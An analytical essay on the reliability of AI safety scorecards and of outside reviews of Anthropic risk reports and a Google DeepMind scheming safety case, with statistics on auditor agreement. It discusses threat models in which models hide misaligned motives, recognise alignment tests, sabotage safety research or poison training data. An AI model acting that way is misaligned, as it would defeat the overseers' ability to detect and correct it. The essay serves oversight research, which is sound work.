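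SaferAI makes its judgements unusually easy to challenge. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, more than 100,000 words in total, so an outsider could score a sample of the frameworks blind and compare the results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third. Helping to write a document could make a rater more generous towards it, or could simply mean that its writers knew what the criteria would be. A second set of scores from people with no connection to G42 would help here too.

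Even perfect agreement between raters would not show that a highly rated framework works, because Stelling and colleagues score whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company that defines clear capability thresholds scores well even if it has set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

### The AI Safety Index and its confidential grades

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), several experts judge the same evidence, so the index could produce data on rater agreement, which SaferAI's method cannot. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven experts gave each company a letter grade for each domain they were assigned. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an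 A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so the published averages don't show how far the experts disagreed.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two companies near the bottom, scored 0.88 and 0.87. Adjacent letter grades are usually 0.3 apart, so if all seven experts graded a domain, one expert moving one grade would change that domain's average by about 0.04 and the overall score by about 0.007. One or two such changes would erase the gap. The domain grades do not explain Z.ai's higher score, since the two companies have the same letter in five domains and Alibaba is ahead in the sixth, governance, with a D− to Z.ai's F.

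The 0.01 gap between the average scores of Z.ai and Alibaba could mean that all seven experts regard the companies as practically equal, or that four score Z.ai 0.60 higher while three score Alibaba 0.78 higher. To judge any gap, a reader needs to know how much the difference between the two companies' scores varies from expert to expert. If the standard deviation of those differences were 0.5 (an invented figure), the standard error of the average gap would be 0.5/√7, or 0.19, and a gap below about 0.4 could easily be due to chance. The order of Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI (0.65) would then mean little, but Google DeepMind's lead over Meta (2.01 to 1.32) would probably be real. The institute could publish the standard deviation for each domain without revealing who gave which grade.

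The experts also decide how much each indicator counts. The current harms domain has nine indicators, from safety benchmarks and watermarking to military use. According to the report, the experts explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on it. Two experts who agree on every fact can therefore give different grades, and one expert can weight the same indicator differently for different companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency. Fixed weights would probably help only a little, judging by the sustainability ratings, where differences in weights caused 6% of the divergence.

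The experts also disagreed about how to treat missing information. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. The Cochrane reviewers and the panel that re-rated their trials had the same disagreement, about whether missing information counts against the author or leaves the question open.

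If experts interpret missing disclosures differently, scores should be least stable for the companies that publish least. The four editions so far fit this pattern: the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the July and December 2025 editions of the *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the July 2026 edition.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
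| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | not included | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not included | not included | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | not included | not included | not included | 0.33 |

Anthropic's score has moved by no more than 0.03 since July 2025. DeepSeek's rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55, and Z.ai's also rose and fell. Some of these changes may reflect what the companies did. xAI's score, for instance, fell sharply in the first edition for which it did not return the institute's questionnaire. But the indicators and the panel also changed, and only four of the six experts from July 2025 were still on the panel a year later. Comparing those four experts' grades across editions would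 show whether the companies or the graders had changed, but only the institute can do this.

Ranks exaggerate these changes in score. The 2026 report highlights Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth. In December 2025, only 0.07 separated fourth from sixth, and five companies were within 0.19 of one another, so a modest gain of 0.22 was enough to move Meta past two companies whose scores fell.

### Meta against Google DeepMind

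The scorecards mostly agree on which companies rank highest. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in SaferAI's ratings and in the last three editions of the AI Safety Index. The order of the companies behind them varies by scorecard, most clearly for Meta and Google DeepMind.

Stein-Perlman (2025) scores companies on what they do to prevent catastrophe, in categories that include planning and sharing information about risks. An older scorecard from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence graded companies' written responses about their safety policies. The table gives the AI Lab Watch totals that Stelling and colleagues quote.

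| Scorecard | Google DeepMind | Meta | What the raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre | 75% | 48% | Written responses on safety policies |
| AI Lab Watch | 20% | 5% | Actions against catastrophic risk |
| SaferAI | 20% | 21% | Published safety frameworks only |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 2.08 | 1.10 | Six domains, one of them frameworks |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 2.01 | 1.32 | Six domains, one of them frameworks |

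Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. They count only explicit commitments in a company's framework, and they found that Meta's framework made more of these on risk modelling and post-release monitoring, while Google DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other scorecards also credit work such as safety research, where Google DeepMind has a stronger record.

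The AI Safety Index offers a way to test whether scope explains the apparent conflict, because one of its domains covers only safety frameworks. If so, Meta and Google DeepMind should have similar grades in that domain and more different grades elsewhere. In July 2025 both got a D+ for their frameworks. In July 2026 Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a C−, one step apart. They were also one step apart on governance, but two to four steps apart in the other four domains. So most of the apparent conflict comes from what the raters were asked to judge.

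Agreement between the two scorecards is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, though, because the two sets of raters are not independent. In 2025 the institute relied on SaferAI's own analysis for the frameworks domain. In 2026 the institute's own panel did the scoring, but the institute still used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected. It also takes AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research as a starting point for another domain. If SaferAI had overlooked a commitment in Meta's framework, the institute's experts could easily have missed it too, and the two scorecards would have agreed despite the error.

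One person, Stein-Perlman, assigns every score in AI Lab Watch, so there is no inter-rater agreement to measure. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that announced the current version, Stein-Perlman wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and described the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. That information is useful whatever the percentages mean, and a single rater can apply one standard to every company. But one reader asked Stein-Perlman what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and a second rater would need to know that to reproduce the scores.

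Some disputes about rankings would remain even if every rater agreed. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mistral, a French company that came last in the 2026 index, said the approach penalises developers who release their models openly, and argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls their situation requires. One of the index's indicators is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is very hard to do once anyone can download it. The Transparency Index tended to favour open developers in 2023 because openness was much of what it measured, and two of the three open developers outscored every other company. Whoever writes the criteria has to decide before scoring starts whether open release should count for or against a company.

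## Outside reviews of AI risk reports and safety cases

A review of a risk report assesses whether one company's evidence supports its conclusion, whereas a scorecard applies the same criteria to many companies. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and a separate team of six reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in April 2026. Each review gives one team's joint opinion, so none of them provides a measure of inter-rater reliability. They do show where careful reviewers disagree with a developer, and two reviewers could disagree with each other on the same points.

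| METR's review | What METR had to work with | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers, one structured interview | Agrees on the risk, with three significant objections to the argument |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | Agrees on the risk, but finds several subclaims weak |
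| May 2026, automated research | Report, other private material, knowledge from an earlier review | The report does not adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the report only | Best guess is that the risk was low, but the report is far from adequate |
| November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |

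### The review of the 2025 pilot report

Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage was a practice exercise. Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold at which Anthropic expected to need such a report, and Anthropic (2025) presented the two reviews it commissioned as a trial of a possible accountability process. The reviewers' conclusions did not affect whether Anthropic complied with its own policy.

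METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. On 20 August 2025, a small METR team received an unredacted draft, sample data from Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Some METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts, so the team was partly judging a text that colleagues had helped improve.

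METR then listed the facts its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that it had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, a small test of agreement about the facts. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

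The checklist turned up a mistake in Anthropic's first reply, which said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Had METR accepted the first reply, a second reviewer given the same reply would probably have made the same error. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic made a similar correction a year later, retroactively changing one of its risk ratings after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

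For each of 16 claims in the pilot report, METR assessed whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim based on the report or other sources.

| Claims in Anthropic's report | Number | Significant issue with the reasoning | Significant issue with the information | METR fully agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusions | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
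| Ways the model could commit sabotage | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| General claims about the model's abilities and goals | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

METR fully agreed with 14 claims and "mostly" agreed with the other two. Because these ratings are so lopsided, it would be hard to measure how far a second reviewer agreed with METR. If a second reviewer also fully agreed with 14 claims but had reservations about a different two, the reviewers would match on 12 of the 16, or 75%. They would be expected to match on 78% by chance, so kappa would be −0.14. To get a meaningful figure, an organiser would have to add claims that a good reviewer ought to reject.

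Inconsistent labels would also make agreement harder to measure. METR described the sabotage risk as "low" in the executive summary of its review and "very low" in the body. Anthropic uses the two phrases as separate ratings, so a researcher coding METR's verdict could record either agreement or a one-step disagreement, depending on which passage they used.

### How serious is a flaw?

METR raised twelve objections, grading nine minor and three significant. One significant objection concerned the model's motives. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hardly hide a deceptive plan, because it would have to devise the plan without writing down any of its reasoning. METR replied that the model might hide a bad motive without planning to, because training could have made hiding it a habit, especially if training had put pressure on the chain of thought.

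Anthropic relied heavily on an alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model has aims its makers did not intend. METR also thought Opus 4 might have learned to recognise such tests without reasoning about them, in which case good behaviour during the assessment would be weak evidence about its aims.

METR's remaining significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions required for two of the routes to sabotage: interfering with safety research and poisoning the training data of future models. METR pointed out that existing models could conceivably carry out this sabotage if the company took no precautions.

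METR's severity grades depend on its judgment of the report's key conclusion. It calls an issue critical if it is likely to affect that conclusion, and significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the conclusion. METR wrote that its concern about the tests "casts meaningful doubt on Anthropic's argument", but graded it significant because experience with earlier models and the very limited abilities of Opus 4 made it less worrying. Another reviewer could read the argument the same way and find the same flaw, but have to call it critical because they thought Opus 4 was more capable than METR did.

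This may partly explain why the software evaluators who shared a full list of 93 problems still chose different top tens. An audit form could separate the two judgements by asking first how badly a flaw damages the argument as written, and then how much it changes the reviewer's own estimate of the risk. For the tests, METR might well have answered the first question by saying that the flaw badly damaged the argument.

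### Two reviews of the same report

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the pilot report internally for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Both they and METR endorsed Anthropic's assessment of the risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman says that the internal team had all the same information as the report's writers and disputed some of their framings.

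Agreement between two review teams on a single report is weak evidence of reliability, particularly when the developer had already reached the same verdict. The overlap between the concerns each team raised would be more informative, since it would suggest how much each team had missed. But the published reviews are poorly suited to measuring that overlap. Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review shortly after METR started work, so METR could have picked up a concern there that it would not have found alone.

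Revision also removed evidence of what reviewers first found. An earlier version of METR's review had 23 issues, 17 minor and 6 significant, while the published version had 12. Anthropic had dealt with some of the 23 by changing the report or answering METR's questions, and METR had added others, so at least 11 of the original issues were gone by publication. If the internal team had also noticed some of those, anyone comparing the final documents would miss that overlap. To measure overlap, organisers need to keep the list each team writes before the teams see each other's work and before the developer responds.

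Even with clean lists, the result would depend on how someone divided the concerns. Three of METR's twelve involve the same worry, that training taught Opus 4 to conceal misbehaviour without reasoning about it in writing. These are the objections about hidden motives and tests, and a minor one about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing it properly. METR refers back to this worry when it explains the objection about tests. In a hypothetical internal list of eight concerns, one might cover all three of these, while three others each match one of METR's remaining items.

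| How the person matching the lists counts | METR's concerns | Internal team's concerns | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the paragraph to one of METR's three items | 12 | 8 | 4 | 25% |
| Merges METR's three items into one | 10 | 8 | 4 | 29% |
| Splits the paragraph into three | 12 | 10 | 6 | 38% |

All three methods are defensible and apply to the same documents. A merged concern would also need a new severity grade, because METR graded two of the three items significant and one minor.

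Not every listed concern is a flaw. Bowman and colleagues did not endorse all of the reviewers' objections, and they thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements.

### Evidence that arrives after the report

METR's next review, in March 2026, covered a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and another draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". However, it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments (METR, 2026).

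METR's main disagreement was again about the alignment assessment. This time it had concrete evidence rather than just a suspicion, because it knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. The assessment may therefore have missed other behaviour of the same kind. METR also repeated its worry that the model could recognise when it was being tested.

METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. The same experts reading the same document before release would not have had this evidence and could have reached a more hesitant verdict. Two auditors can disagree just because they did their reviews at different times, so a study of their agreement should set a cutoff date for the information they may use. Weeks without incident are also much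 better evidence against a clumsy failure than against a model that waits for a good opportunity.

Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, and METR wrote a separate review of each version. METR recommends that readers use its review of the February version, which it received first. Studies of agreement should also use reviews of the first version, because a developer's replies can change the result, as they did for the Transparency Index.

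In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. This was a judgement of the argument, and the risk may still have been very low. If a board asked two reviewers "do you accept this report?", one could say no because the argument was inadequate, while the other could say yes because they thought the risk was in fact very low. The thirty calculus instructors who split over sound reasoning and a correct answer faced the same ambiguity.

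METR also drew on private information from an earlier review of Anthropic. Such experience makes a reviewer better informed, but a newcomer given the May documents would not have been rating quite the same evidence.

### Agreement on "low" for different reasons

The October 2026 review shows most clearly how much a shared verdict can hide. Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic engaged them before announcing the closer access it now gives METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right.

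The reviewers were confident mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training, which aims to give models the intended values, contributed less. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader of that version might well have rated the safeguards more favorably.

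Anthropic's argument relies on a wider range of claims. Only the first of its eight is about the limits of what the models can do covertly. Three concern whether the models are misaligned, and two concern whether safeguards would stop them. Someone who rejected those five could still reach "low" based on the first.

The difference between the two routes matters once the next model arrives. In a simplified calculation with invented numbers, a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, has the motive, and gets past the safeguards.

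| | Developer's estimate | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model is capable enough | 20% | 1% |
| If capable, it has the motive | 2% | 20% |
| If it tries, the safeguards fail | 30% | 60% |
| Risk from the current model | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Risk from a later model that is certainly capable enough | 0.6% | 12% |

The developer and the reviewer agree exactly about the current model but differ twentyfold about its successor. An audit that recorded only their verdicts would count this as perfect agreement. If it also recorded which claims each relied on, a board could see that the reviewer's approval would no longer hold as soon as capabilities improved, whereas the developer's might last longer.

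Doubts about the methods weaken the verdict in another way. If an assessment would give the result "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, a "low" result multiplies the odds in favour of low risk by only about 1.4, however many reviewers accept it.

Anthropic's August report also contains a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. The review could catch errors of logic or fact, but it is worth very little as a second opinion on whether Claude has hidden aims, because a model with hidden aims would have a strong reason to approve the assessment.

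A review that accepts a conclusion but criticises the argument for it is easy to quote selectively, because a press release could truthfully mention either point alone. Mowshowitz (2026) included both in a section heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, where he wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

### Closer access and less to show for it

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper review of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had shared a private version of the August report and a large amount of internal data. METR judged the risk from automated research to be low but thought a warning threshold might already have been crossed. A reviewer can therefore accept a developer's risk rating and still doubt its statement that a threshold remains uncrossed, so an audit form needs a separate box for each.

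METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the private evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

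The redactions in 2025 were small. METR assessed them against four criteria: their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It found them justified and considered only two kinds material: some estimates of the computing effort behind Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. An outsider with the public report could have retraced most of the review. By November 2026 METR knew far more about Anthropic's research, but outsiders could check less of how METR had reached its conclusions.

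Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop while people have to rely on opaque judgement. Publishing everything has a serious drawback, since details that help outsiders check the risk from automated research may also help a competitor automate it. Giving a second assessor the same confidential access would avoid this problem, though the public would still have to trust both assessors.

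### Six reviewers and a Google DeepMind safety case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe METR's reviews of Anthropic as the closest comparable work they knew of. Unlike METR, they reviewed the safety case without private evidence. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and commented on a draft near the end.

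The safety case concerns whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming. Google DeepMind argues first that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being watched. It then uses tests on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The conclusion depends on both claims, because if a model could cause severe harm without stealth, failing stealth tests would not show that Gemini is safe.

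Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper. The reviewer breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. The aim is a case with no credible doubt left that could change its conclusion. This is a more demanding test than asking whether a reviewer, all things considered, agrees that the risk is low. METR's confidence in Opus 4 rested partly on experience with earlier models, and a reviewer using Assurance 2.0 would want that reasoning written into the case so that others could challenge it.

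Each of the six reviewers first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. Lists made at this stage are well suited to measuring overlap between reviewers. The team then worked together, brainstorming ways the model could cause harm and dividing up the rest of the analysis. Two members checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. This is an efficient way to find defeaters, but each branch had only one independent reader, so the list cannot show how often two readers would find the same defeater. SaferAI's scorecard had the same limitation.

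Two reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence with confirmation theory, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For example, one reviewer might think that a model without stealth capabilities would fail a stealth test 90% of the time and a model with them 10% of the time. A failure would then be strong evidence that the model lacks these capabilities, with a ratio of nine to one. A colleague who suspects that a stealthy model would fail on purpose might raise the 10% to 60%, which lowers the ratio to 1.5 to one. Barrett and colleagues found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful. Reviewers might do better to compare their reasons for such numbers than to average them.

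Barrett and colleagues' most concrete challenge was to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to a privileged system made a change without trying to hide anything, and the ordinary checks failed to stop it. Google DeepMind had said that threat modelling and examples supported its claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found neither formal modelling nor worked examples in the paper, and considered the claim an intuitive analogy.

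### Who defines severe harm

Whether these two accidents count against the safety case depends on the meaning of "severe harm", which Google DeepMind's paper did not define. In other work, the company describes severe harms as incidents consequential enough to "significantly harm humanity" and says that society must decide which harms qualify. Barrett and colleagues considered it impossible to review the case without defining its central term, so they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

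By that standard the CrowdStrike failure is severe, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half the required amount, so one of the two main counterexamples does not meet the reviewers' own standard. It still shows how quickly a bad change can get past ordinary controls. A reader could reasonably exclude both incidents under the phrase "significantly harm humanity". A second review team that chose a stricter definition might never have listed this defeater, and anyone comparing the two lists would think that team less thorough when it had only defined the phrase differently. The analysts of the ammonia plant had the same trouble with "catastrophic rupture".

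The system's boundaries were equally unclear. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the safety case covered the language model alone or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. These boundaries affect how strict a reviewer should be. Barrett and colleagues borrowed a scheme from the car industry that rates a hazard by the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it, and how well someone could control it. Deployment across Google would mean high exposure, and they concluded that the case probably called for a high level of rigour. A team that assumed deployment to one research group would have set a lower standard and might have accepted the same evidence.

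They were also unsure whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it as exploratory research. A gap that is normal in a research paper would be alarming in a release decision. The case included no conditions under which it would stop being valid, although it depends on a model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers actively try to improve. Situational awareness, for instance, makes an AI product more useful.

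Google DeepMind could have settled several of these questions with a few sentences. METR's checklist did this for Anthropic by establishing, before the final verdict, what METR could assume. Such an exchange would not end disagreement about whether ordinary oversight can stop a determined insider, because that is a factual question with little evidence. An organiser who wants to know how much reviewers really disagree should first have the developer settle the definitions, then ask the reviewers to mark each defeater as a complaint about wording, a gap in the evidence or a claim they believe to be false.

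Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers independently work out how the system could cause severe harm, then compare their analysis with the developer's. When they tried this with Google DeepMind's threat model, they found routes to harm that do not require a scheming model, such as staff relying too heavily on AI and letting safety controls decay. A reviewer who only follows the developer's list is unlikely to think of these. But independent analysis leaves reviewers to make the kinds of choices that made the ammonia teams' estimates diverge, so a review process that finds more omissions may also show less agreement between reviewers.

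## What level of agreement an audit of a safety case would need

The published outside reviews do not show how often two auditors would reach the same verdict on a safety case. A regulator could still decide in advance how much agreement to require, but none of the minimum figures in textbooks suits this purpose well. The right figure depends on how many safety cases are unsound, how much harm follows from accepting an unsound one, and how the auditors' opinions are combined into a decision.

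### Where the usual cut-offs come from

The statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the best-known scale for interpreting kappa in 1977. They called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They used the labels to discuss an example about neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis, and they described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". The labels also don't adjust for the mix of cases, so the same two auditors can be rated "substantial" when half the claims are unsound but only "fair" when one in twenty is.

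Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. These figures began as a working rule in a 1969 study of television violence that Krippendorff co-wrote. Krippendorff later argued that the standard should be higher when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences, and far higher when lives depend on the result, but gave no formula for setting it.

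The psychologist Jum Nunnally came closest to addressing the auditor's problem. In the 1978 edition of *Psychometric Theory*, Nunnally considered schools that put children in special classes if their IQ was below 70, so a few points could decide a child's education. For such decisions Nunnally set a minimum reliability of 0.90 and preferred 0.95, because even at 0.90 the typical error in a score is nearly a third of the standard deviation of all the scores. This reasoning accounts for the imprecision of scores but not for how much worse it might be to misplace one child than another, so the 0.90 minimum is not based on the harm from a wrong decision either.

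### From a correlation to a wrong verdict

Suppose two auditors score the same safety cases, their scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, and each auditor passes the better half. The share of cases on which they give the same verdict is:

same verdict = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The formula has a geometric explanation. Each safety case can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and each of two auditors measures how far the point lies in one direction. The correlation between their measurements is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Each auditor's pass mark is a line through the centre of the sheet, at right angles to that auditor's direction, and the auditors disagree about the points that fall between the two lines. At a correlation of 0.80 the angle is 37 degrees, so the two wedges between the lines cover 74 of the 360 degrees, or about a fifth of the cases.

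Auditors' verdicts also need to be correct. If two equally good auditors make independent errors, their scores correlate only because both follow the true quality of the case. Each auditor's correlation with true quality is then the square root of r, and using that in place of r in the same formula gives the share of correct verdicts. The last two columns of the table instead cover auditors who each fail only the worst 10% of cases.

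| Correlation between auditors | Same verdict, half fail | Correct verdict, half fail | Same verdict, 10% fail | Second auditor confirms a failure, 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 63% | 72% | 85% | 27% |
| 0.667 | 73% | 80% | 89% | 44% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 85% | 91% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 86% | 90% | 94% | 69% |

Krippendorff's stricter cut-off thus allows about one wrong verdict in seven, and Nunnally's minimum allows one in ten. The 85% agreement in the top row, where few cases fail, is only slightly better than chance, since auditors who failed 10% of cases at random would agree on 82%. A developer that fails its audit in that row would have nearly a three-in-four chance of passing with the next auditor.

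The table assumes that auditors are equally strict and share no errors, and real audits would be unlikely to fully meet these assumptions. If one auditor's marks ran half a standard deviation lower while the pass mark stayed the same, agreement at a correlation of 0.80 would drop from 80% to 75%. If polished writing accounted for half of what the auditors' marks have in common, the auditors would still agree on 80% of cases, but the share of correct verdicts would fall from 85% to 72%.

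The formula also gives the reliability needed for an acceptable error rate. If half the cases should fail, an audit needs a reliability of 0.976 to get 5% of verdicts wrong and 0.999 to get 1% wrong. If one auditor has a reliability of 0.40, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a panel of 60 people for the first target and about 1,500 for the second. No audit will use panels that large. The numbers are so high because some safety cases lie almost exactly at the pass mark, where even a big panel's verdicts are close to chance. Far fewer people can judge a case well above or well below the mark, so a developer can make an audit more trustworthy by leaving a wide margin of safety.

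### A requirement based on costs

A cut-off can be based on the harm that wrong release decisions would do after an audit. Suppose that one safety case in ten is unsound, and that releasing a model on an unsound case does 100 times as much harm as holding back a model whose case is sound. To minimize expected harm, a regulator should then allow release only if the odds that the case is unsound are below 1 to 100.

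Before the audit, the odds that the case is unsound are 1 to 9. If the auditor gives the right verdict with probability a, whether the case is sound or unsound, a pass multiplies those odds by (1 − a)/a. A pass from an auditor who is right 90% of the time lowers them to 1 to 81, which is not quite low enough, and the auditor would have to be right 92% of the time. The table gives the accuracy needed for three cost ratios and the agreement two such auditors would show if their errors were independent.

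| Cost of a wrong release relative to a wrong delay | Accuracy needed | Agreement between two such auditors | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 53% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 100 times | 92% | 85% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 times | 99.1% | 98% | 0.91 |

In the top row, the odds of 1 to 9 are so close to the limit of 1 to 10 that almost any evidence is enough. In the middle row, a kappa in Landis and Koch's "moderate" range is enough. In the bottom row, even Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80 is too low. A catastrophe that kills many people probably belongs in the bottom row or below it. People will disagree about the ratio, though, and developers and the public have reason to choose different ones.

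One auditor is unlikely to be right 99% of the time about a question as hard as whether a model would hide a dangerous aim, but several less accurate auditors could reach the same standard together. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, one pass leaves the odds at 1 to 81, two passes at 1 to 729, and three at 1 to 6,561. Three passes easily meet the standard in the table's bottom row, but this depends almost entirely on the auditors' errors being independent.

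### Combining several auditors

The rule for combining auditors' opinions can matter more than the quality of each opinion. Suppose each of three auditors has a 50% chance of catching a fatal flaw in an unsound case and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound one.

| Rule | Unsound case blocked | Sound case blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor alone | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block | 87.5% | 27% |
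| Two of the three must object | 50% | 3% |
| All three must object | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Any one can object, then a joint check decides | 79% | 3% |

A majority vote is no better than one auditor at stopping unsound cases here, because voting improves detection only when each auditor catches flaws more than half the time. Letting any auditor block the release catches most of the flaws, but it also stops many sound cases. If 5 cases in 100 are unsound, this rule would block about 30, and only 4 of those would be unsound.

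The bottom row is based on the assumption that, once one auditor raises an objection, all three examine it together and judge it correctly 90% of the time, for real and mistaken objections alike. The 90% is a guess and may be too high, given how the software evaluators disagreed about severity. Even so, the row suggests that it makes sense for auditors to search for objections separately and then judge them together.

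These gains shrink if the auditors have the same blind spots. Suppose anyone trained in the auditors' field would miss the same third of the fatal flaws, and each auditor catches 75% of the rest. Each auditor still catches half of all the fatal flaws, but three together catch 66% instead of 87.5%, and a fourth from the same field adds less than one percentage point. A fourth auditor from another field, who catches half the flaws regardless of which ones the others catch, would instead raise the total to 83%.

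The auditors with shared blind spots would also look more reliable. Two of them would have 60% overlap between their lists of flaws, compared with 33% for two independent auditors, but together they would catch fewer flaws (62.5% against 75%).

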